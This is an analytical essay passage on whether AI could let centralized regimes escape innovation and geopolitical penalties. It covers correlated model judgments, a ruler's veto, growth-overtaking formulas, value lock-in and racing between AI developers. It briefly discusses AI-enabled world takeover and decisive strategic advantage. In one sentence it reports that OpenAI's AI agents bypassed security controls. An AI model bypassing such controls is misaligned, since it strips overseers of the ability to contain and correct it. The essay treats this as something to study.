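Frey doubts that AI can replace independent explorers. He writes that language models "default to statistical consensus". One trained in 1633, the year the Inquisition condemned Galileo, would have placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, and one trained on nineteenth-century books would have described human flight as impossible. In his view, breakthroughs come from letting more people experiment and making it easier for newcomers to start.

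Part of Frey's evidence is now out of date. In 2025 he pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half of one per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. New training methods and larger models together produced much of the improvement in reasoning, so Frey may still be right that size alone was not enough. But ARC scores no longer support the claim that AI cannot handle unfamiliar problems.

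High test scores also leave open whether AI could replace independent inventors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such tests may not reflect how far AI has automated real research. The test problems have right answers, and someone else has already decided that they are worth solving.

The example of 1633 is also weaker than it looks. Most people who had read only the standard books of that time would have agreed with the Inquisition, but Galileo had also looked through a telescope. An AI that can run experiments could find that its books were wrong. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a system at a Swedish university that does this on a small scale. It picks out open questions about yeast, recommends experiments to test them, and revises its knowledge based on the results.

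Invention also requires persistence when early tests fail. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift but could not measure it until the 1830s because their instruments were too crude. A researcher who dropped every hypothesis after one failed test would have rejected the Earth's motion in Galileo's time. Kirgis and colleagues' agents behaved rather like that researcher. The remaining part of Frey's argument is therefore less about whether AI can have an unorthodox idea than about whether anybody will stay with it when the early results are poor.

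Another reply, from Anthropic, is that breakthroughs matter less than Frey supposes. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at this work. A regime could do well for a long time on such improvements, as Japanese manufacturers did. But Anthropic's example comes from a young field in which more computing has reliably brought better results, and the same approach would not have led a maker of vacuum tubes to invent the transistor.

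An AI discovery may depend on free researchers elsewhere. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery, in molecular biology, according to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (MIT Technology Review Japan). Critics object that treating the AI as the discoverer misrepresents how new knowledge is produced, which is through collaboration and a growing collection of tools. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same biological system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude.

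### Are a thousand copies a thousand attempts?

Division helped Columbus because several courts judged his plan separately. A ruler with a thousand AI researchers may not get the same benefit if they are all copies of one model. The copies have learned from the same data in the same way, so they may all reject an idea for the same reason.

Suppose that with probability *r* all the copies share a single judgement, and otherwise each judges alone. In both cases, a judge backs a given new idea with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of *n* copies backs it is

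0.2*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>)

| Chance of a shared judgement (*r*) | Ten copies | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Five courts that judge independently back the idea with probability 0.67. A thousand copies do better only if *r* is below about 0.41. Adding copies hardly helps when *r* is high, because extra copies are useful only when they disagree.

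A divided society can also run copies. If five laboratories each used a thousand copies of a different model with an *r* of 0.9, and the models did not influence one another, the chance that at least one laboratory would back the idea would be 1 − 0.72<sup>5</sup>, or 0.81. AI would then raise the chance from 0.2 to 0.28 for the single ruler and from 0.67 to 0.81 for the five laboratories.

A thousand fully independent copies would also approve almost every bad project, as any large polyarchy does. That does little harm where a trial takes a few minutes of computing. In chemistry or agriculture, someone would still have to choose among the proposals.

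No one has measured *r* for research ideas, but several studies suggest that it is well above zero. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this holds for research, the figure of 0.81 for five laboratories is too optimistic, and division between AI companies protects a society less than it appears to.

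Human scientists who use AI may converge too. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI use was associated with a fall of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics studied. Productive scientists may have been more likely to take up AI, and much of the period studied predates chatbots. The narrowing is also small if each scientist does much more work. It matters more if the abandoned topics were unusual ones with little data, which seems likely because AI has less to learn from on those topics.

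A chemistry project in 2026 shows how one hidden mistake can spread through a whole programme. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Google and the firm Molecule.one used AI to propose a new reaction and plan 384 experiments, which a robotic laboratory then ran. Nearly all of them contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither the AI nor the chemists who adjusted the plan had noticed. Chemists found the fault afterwards, and one experiment that happened to leave out the troublesome ingredient had worked. For finding that fault, the 384 experiments were little more useful than two would have been. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded.

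Researchers have found ways to get more variety from models. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that models give typical answers partly because the people who rate answers during training prefer familiar text. Asking models for several answers, with the probability of each, instead of a single answer made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This suggests that models can produce more varied answers than they usually do, though more variety in creative writing does not guarantee more variety in scientific hypotheses.

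Besides changing the wording, a ruler could train several models on different data, or have each copy argue for a different hypothesis for a year whether or not it looked promising. He might then get objections from software on command, which he seldom gets from officials who owe him their jobs. This is the most promising way for a fused regime to imitate independent inventors, and it would cost much less than paying a thousand rival institutes.

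Disagreement would still occur only where the ruler, or the people who write the instructions, thought to ask for it. Nobody told the chemistry system to question those two ingredients, because nobody suspected them. A regime that makes every model follow one political doctrine also deliberately increases *r*. The effect might be negligible in battery chemistry, but it would be much larger in economics, history or public health, where an honest finding can embarrass the government.

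### The ruler's veto

Even if AI produced every good idea, someone would have to decide which ones to use. In an empire, that person is the ruler or an official who answers to him. He would have to approve more than two-thirds of those ideas for his country to match five independent courts. If he rejected an idea, there would be no other ruler to take it to, whether it came from a human inventor or from AI.

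A ruler can also insist on a bad idea. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and promised better harvests. In 1948 Lysenko's doctrine became official, and geneticists across the Soviet Union lost their posts. Lysenko kept his influence until Khrushchev fell in 1964. Some geneticists kept working under other titles, and physicists sheltered a few of them in nuclear institutes, whose work the state needed too much to interfere with. A ruler whose researchers were AI models could stop a line of work completely and retrain the models so that their output no longer mentioned it.

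On the other hand, AI would make such a mistake easier to repair once the ruler, or his successor, had admitted it. Soviet biology had lost a generation of teachers and students, whom the government could not replace by decree. A government with foreign textbooks and capable models might rebuild a field in months. AI could shorten the recovery without speeding up the decision to change course. How much this reduces the adaptation penalty depends on how long rulers hold out, and that wait is usually the worse part of the delay for the people living under the policy.

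If AI made a ruler more secure, he might veto new techniques less often, because they would threaten him less. If the state's software invents a better loom and the state's robots run it, no class of rich inventors or factory workers appears. And if AI can sort camera footage and informers' reports well enough to make revolt hopeless, the ruler can take the extra income without worrying about who else gains.

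Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports this only for some rulers, because in it the rulers who block new techniques are those who are only partly secure. With the numbers used earlier for a technique that raises output by 20 per cent, a ruler blocks it if his chance of surviving its introduction is between about 67 and 83 per cent. If AI raised that chance from 75 to 90 per cent, he would go from opposing the technique to supporting it, but if AI raised it from 60 to 75 per cent, he would go from supporting it to opposing it. A weak ruler who became secure gradually could therefore grow more hostile to invention before he grew more welcoming.

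The model also assumes that a secure ruler wants his country to be richer because he can tax the gain. A real ruler may already have all the palaces and guards he wants, and a new industry brings him trouble even if it doesn't threaten his power. If he no longer needs his subjects' skills or consent, he has one less reason to care whether they prosper.

AI may not make the ruler feel safe. The people who run the research software would control something more valuable than any minister of electronics ever did, and a ruler who no longer feared merchants might fear these people instead. He could split the software among rival agencies, each with its own models and staff. This would protect him from a coup and give him some of the independent attempts he lacked. But agencies with their own budgets, experts and AI would begin to look like separate powers, and he might not let them stay that way.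 He could instead put one trusted person in charge of all the software, but his country would then depend on a single set of judgements, and he would still have one rival.

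## Would rival states still punish a fused regime that has AI?

A ruler can put up with slow invention and late corrections as long as no other state becomes strong enough to exploit them. These weaknesses matter in geopolitics only if rivals survive long enough to catch up, and how long that takes depends on the regime's size and how much slower it grows than they do.

Suppose a fused regime's economy is *R* times as large as its rival's, but the rival's yearly growth rate is higher by *g*. If both grow continuously, the rival overtakes it after

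ln(*R*) / *g*

years. A rival half the regime's size needs 69 years if it grows one percentage point faster, and about 7 if it grows ten points faster.

Because the old empires were so large, faster-growing rivals needed a long time to overtake them. Around 1700, Qing China had about 30 times as many people as England. If incomes had been equal, England's economy would have needed 340 years to overtake China's by growing one percentage point a year faster. But Britain won the First Opium War of 1839–42, when China's economy was still much larger, because it had better ships and guns. The formula shows when the balance of resources shifts, but a state can win or lose a war long before that.

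### Faster growth leaves less time

AI could speed up everyone's growth, so that the regime faces the penalty sooner. It could also close or reverse the gap in growth, or give the regime a lasting military advantage before its rival catches up. The table applies the formula to a regime twice its rival's size, using invented growth rates.

| What AI does | Regime's growth | Rival's growth | Years until the rival overtakes |
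|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 4% | 69 |
| Speeds up both tenfold | 30% | 40% | 7 |
| Speeds up both and removes most of the penalty | 38% | 40% | 35 |
| Speeds up both and removes the whole penalty | 40% | 40% | Never |
| Speeds up both and reverses the penalty | 42% | 40% | Never, and the regime's lead doubles every 35 years |
| Speeds up both tenfold, but gives the regime a lasting military advantage after five years | 30% | 40% | 7, which is too late |

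Without AI, the penalty in this example reduces the regime's growth by a quarter. In the third row the reduction is only a twentieth, but the rival overtakes the regime in about half the time. If growth became ten times faster, the regime would have more time than it had without AI only if AI cut the penalty to less than a fortieth of growth. A ruler could therefore use AI to make his country much more inventive and still be in more danger than before.

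The formula also assumes that the gap in growth lasts. A regime that is good at copying may instead stay a fixed number of years behind, as Soviet instrument makers did. At 2 per cent growth, a country ten years behind has an income per head 18 per cent below the leader's. At 30 per cent growth, it would be 95 per cent below, but a country four months behind would be only about 10 per cent below, and one with China's population could easily make up for that. If AI makes growth very fast, it will matter a great deal whether a regime is months or years behind.

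### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks what happens if a large economy grows faster because it is large. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which then produce more output. The essay represents this with the equation

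*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's output at the start and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and they grow at 4 and 2 per cent at first. After 20 years the larger has 6 times the output of the smaller, and after 24 years 26 times. The equation gives an infinite output after 25 years, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

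In such a world a fused regime could survive a severe penalty. If concentrated power reduces a regime's growth by a fraction *p* compared with a free country of the same size, a regime *R* times as large as its rival still pulls ahead unless *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. The rival gains on a regime twice its size only if the penalty cuts the regime's growth by more than half.

But smaller countries can trade with one another, and then the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries together could outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. It thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70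 per cent. (A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines a United States that produces more than half of world output and then stops trading, which cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The American share would be unchanged, and a few weeks or months of very fast growth could restore the lost output. But this assumes that output falls equally everywhere, and a country that lost access to machines only its rivals could make might see its output fall much further than theirs.

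The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that techniques spread. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it included a graph showing that results improved as the model did more computing on each question, which made similar models much easier to build. Foreign developers can train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and they can take apart a robot or a chip. American AI companies would want foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American model taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the new robots would be in Germany.

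Open-weight models spread even more easily, because followers do not have to steal or reconstruct them. In May 2026 the best of them were only about four months behind the best closed models. How much this protects followers depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the leader's output doubles every year, a four-month lead gives it a 26 per cent advantage in output. If output doubles every month, the advantage is sixteenfold. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double in about a year just after machines can do all mental work, so copying could at first keep followers fairly close. Followers would still need chips and electricity, since a country with a tenth of the leader's computers can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. The developers of open-weight models could also stop publishing new ones at any time.

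A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought doubts that the United States would do this unless a small group seized power or the country and its allies acted together against authoritarian countries, as they have partly done with chips. A fused regime could forbid such sales more easily, but it might then lose some of the foreign research and techniques that had helped it, as Soviet laboratories lost much of the benefit of one another's work because of secrecy.

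A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI had replaced human researchers, because no people would be left to leak them or spy. This is plausible for research, though the products would still reach foreign buyers. Thefts might also become rarer, but each would be more valuable, because anyone who copied the model would have the researcher as well as its results.

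An economic lead could fade once the leader runs out of things to discover and others catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be far ahead even if everyone had the same techniques. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources, because others would have good reason to stop it.

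### Acting before the rival catches up

Forethought deliberately leaves out military action, which could end the contest much sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world completely a "decisive strategic advantage." If a fused regime gained one in time, its rivals could never punish it for growing more slowly.

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first and its people were tired of war. Soviet spies helped end the monopoly. A ruler who did not need to persuade a parliament or voters might be less restrained, but he would still have to act before others copied his weapons.

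Rival states might try to stop a fused regime's AI project before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that they would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country control over the rest. They could attack data centres through computer networks or, as a last resort, with missiles. Sabotage works only if rivals notice the project in time and can damage it without starting a larger war.

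Rapid growth makes such a crisis more likely. A ruler whose country will fall behind in 69 years can leave the problem to his successors. If it will fall behind in seven, he may still be in office, and he may decide to fight while his country is ahead.

### One regime for the whole world

If a regime had defeated or outgrown all its rivals, none of them could punish it for failing to innovate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AI as capable as people could become a world government in practice if AI then improved very quickly. Even if such a regime could take over, it would not necessarily last.

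The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that freer rivals both outproduced totalitarian states and made succession harder for them. In extracts from his essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, published on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell after less than thirteen years because he lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan concludes that a regime must solve the problem of succession to last. But to keep up with freer countries, it must let its future leaders learn about them, and those leaders may then stop believing in the system. He therefore thinks the greatest dangers are world government and any technology that makes succession easier.

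Caplan's cases support the claim about succession better than the claim about foreign example. Deng had domestic reasons for changing course, since Mao had purged him twice and the country was poor. North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, even though the country borders a much richer and freer one with the same language. Rivals can also help a dictator. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's extracts, argued that a would-be despot in a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for extraordinary powers.

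Later, on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy, put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than 50 per cent, even if a world government already existed. *Stable totalitarianism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls it unlikely because it takes several unlikely steps. If a regime had to take control of a great power, then take control of the world, and then keep it, with a one-in-four chance at each step, it would succeed one time in 64. But AI that made the first step easier would probably help with the others too, so a regime that had completed the first could have a much better chance at the later ones.

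Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could solve the succession problem completely. A dictator's successors reinterpret his wishes, and the officials who carry them out have their own goals. An AI system does not age, and a regime can store exact copies of it. Suppose each of three stored copies of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error. A computer that takes the majority value has about a three-in-a-million chance of getting the digit wrong. It can then repair the bad copy and repeat the check for as long as it has power. If the regime keeps copies in many places, no single disaster would destroy them all.

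Judges can also change what a written constitution means without changing its text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could avoid this problem by storing minds that understand its original goals, so that later systems can ask them how those goals apply to a new case. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim this would be technically possible if developers knew how to build AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it, but they do not predict that anyone will do it.

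The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long-lasting machines would keep the same values. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he criticises a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill. Cities, clubs and companies can last almost indefinitely, he writes, but their values often change. Software can last indefinitely too, yet programmers keep changing what it does, and it decays. Hanson also thinks one power could take over only if a single AI improved extraordinarily fast, which he considers unlikely.

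His examples of cities and companies are weaker against Finnveden and his co-authors, because those organisations replace their members with people who think differently and can't check their present values against exact copies of their founders. The point about software is harder to answer, because a changing world will keep producing situations the original minds never considered, and somebody has to update the system without altering its goals. Even people who took lock-in seriously have found the case for it thin. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its own earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, is not very confident that events with such permanent effects will occur.

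A regime with fixed goals could still be incompetent. It could keep a disastrous farm policy for centuries while aiming to feed everyone, and nobody could compare their harvest with a neighbouring state's. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could no longer leave a government that harmed them. Both penalties could be at their worst in such a world without ever threatening the ruler.

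### When rivals hurry

Rivalry has always carried the danger of war. In AI, it may also lead a developer who fears losing to skip safety tests. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 500 in a disaster. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2 per cent. If only one hurries, it wins nine times in ten, but the risk rises to 6 per cent. If both hurry, their chances of winning are even again and the risk is 10 per cent.

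| A developer's choice | Its expected gain if the other tests | Its expected gain if the other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Test carefully | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Hurry | 90 − 30 = 60 | 50 − 50 = 0 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 0 when they could have had 40. With these numbers, a developer would test only if it stood to lose more than 1,000 in a disaster, or ten times the prize. Developers who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether to slow down. Much of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people who have no part in the decision.

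More independent developers make this worse. Columbus had a better chance of finding a backer because there were several courts he could ask, and a dangerous project is likewise more likely to go ahead when several developers can each decide to pursue it. If each of five laboratories independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent.

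Companies have acknowledged this pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. But competition does not always prevent restraint. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its AI agents bypassed security controls, though its rivals had not promised to wait.

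That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Evaluators could help with the problem in the table, because a developer has more reason to test carefully if it can see that its rival is doing so, but they do not stop a company that has made no commitment.

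Governments have gone less far. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel can help each side recognise when an incident is an accident, but it does not limit what either side builds.

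Some people want to reduce racing by combining Western companies' AI work in one government-backed project. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, expect such a project to be easier to protect from spies but are unsure how it would affect the race with China. A longer American lead might leave more time for caution, or China might respond by speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson also think a single project would reduce racing within the West less than it seems, because teams inside it could still compete and governments could use regulation to slow separate companies. Competing companies also have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems. Hadshar and Davidson find the overall balance very unclear but lean against a single project because it would concentrate power.

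The Soviet nuclear industry illustrates that last point. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 revealed some of the dangers of its RBMK reactors. Secrecy kept that information from the operators at Chernobyl, where a reactor of the same type exploded in 1986. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. A single AI project could be just as secretive, and if it controlled all the world's AI, nobody outside it could raise the alarm.

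Forethought has also discussed projects that several countries would share. One model is Intelsat, a consortium that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites as commercial infrastructure that members could jointly own and use. Such a project would leave its members politically independent, so they could still object to how it was run. How well this worked would depend on the voting rules and on whether a member who objected could leave with a copy of the technology.

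### Will the rivals stay divided?

The overtaking formula assumes that the freer rival stays free. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Governments extended the vote partly because they needed millions of willing soldiers, and many European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars. Employers needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. Where incomes became more equal and capital could move abroad, the rich had less reason to fear that voters would tax them.

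AI could weaken each of these conditions. Governments that fight with drones need fewer soldiers, and software could replace many educated workers. If the owners of computers and data became much richer than everyone else, they would lose more from redistribution and have more reason to resist democracy. These changes could reinforce each other, because a government that depended less on its citizens could more easily ignore their demands for a share of the wealth. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as an unlikely but extreme risk.

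Von Knebel also expects democracies to lose some of their competitive advantages. He sees no obvious reason why democracies should be better at inventing once AI does most of it. But AI research still depends on which projects people approve and whether anyone may challenge the results, so automation alone would not make the two kinds of government equally good at inventing.

His account of how democracy began is a weaker guide to how it might end. Elites may have granted the vote because they needed soldiers, but citizens who already have it can defend it by voting and through courts and a free press. Armed groups might also obtain cheap autonomous weapons, which could make rulers fear their subjects again, though von Knebel warns of the harm such weapons would do. He accepts that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data, but in one study he cites, only about a fifth of democracies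 that had begun to turn autocratic avoided a complete breakdown.

A fused regime might then escape punishment even if AI did not make it more inventive. Suppose a freer rival would overtake it in 69 years, but after 30 years the rival's government no longer needs its citizens and gradually takes control of the courts, the press and the largest companies. The rival would begin to suffer the same penalties, and the gap in growth would shrink. The two states could go on competing for generations without either falling behind because of how it was governed.
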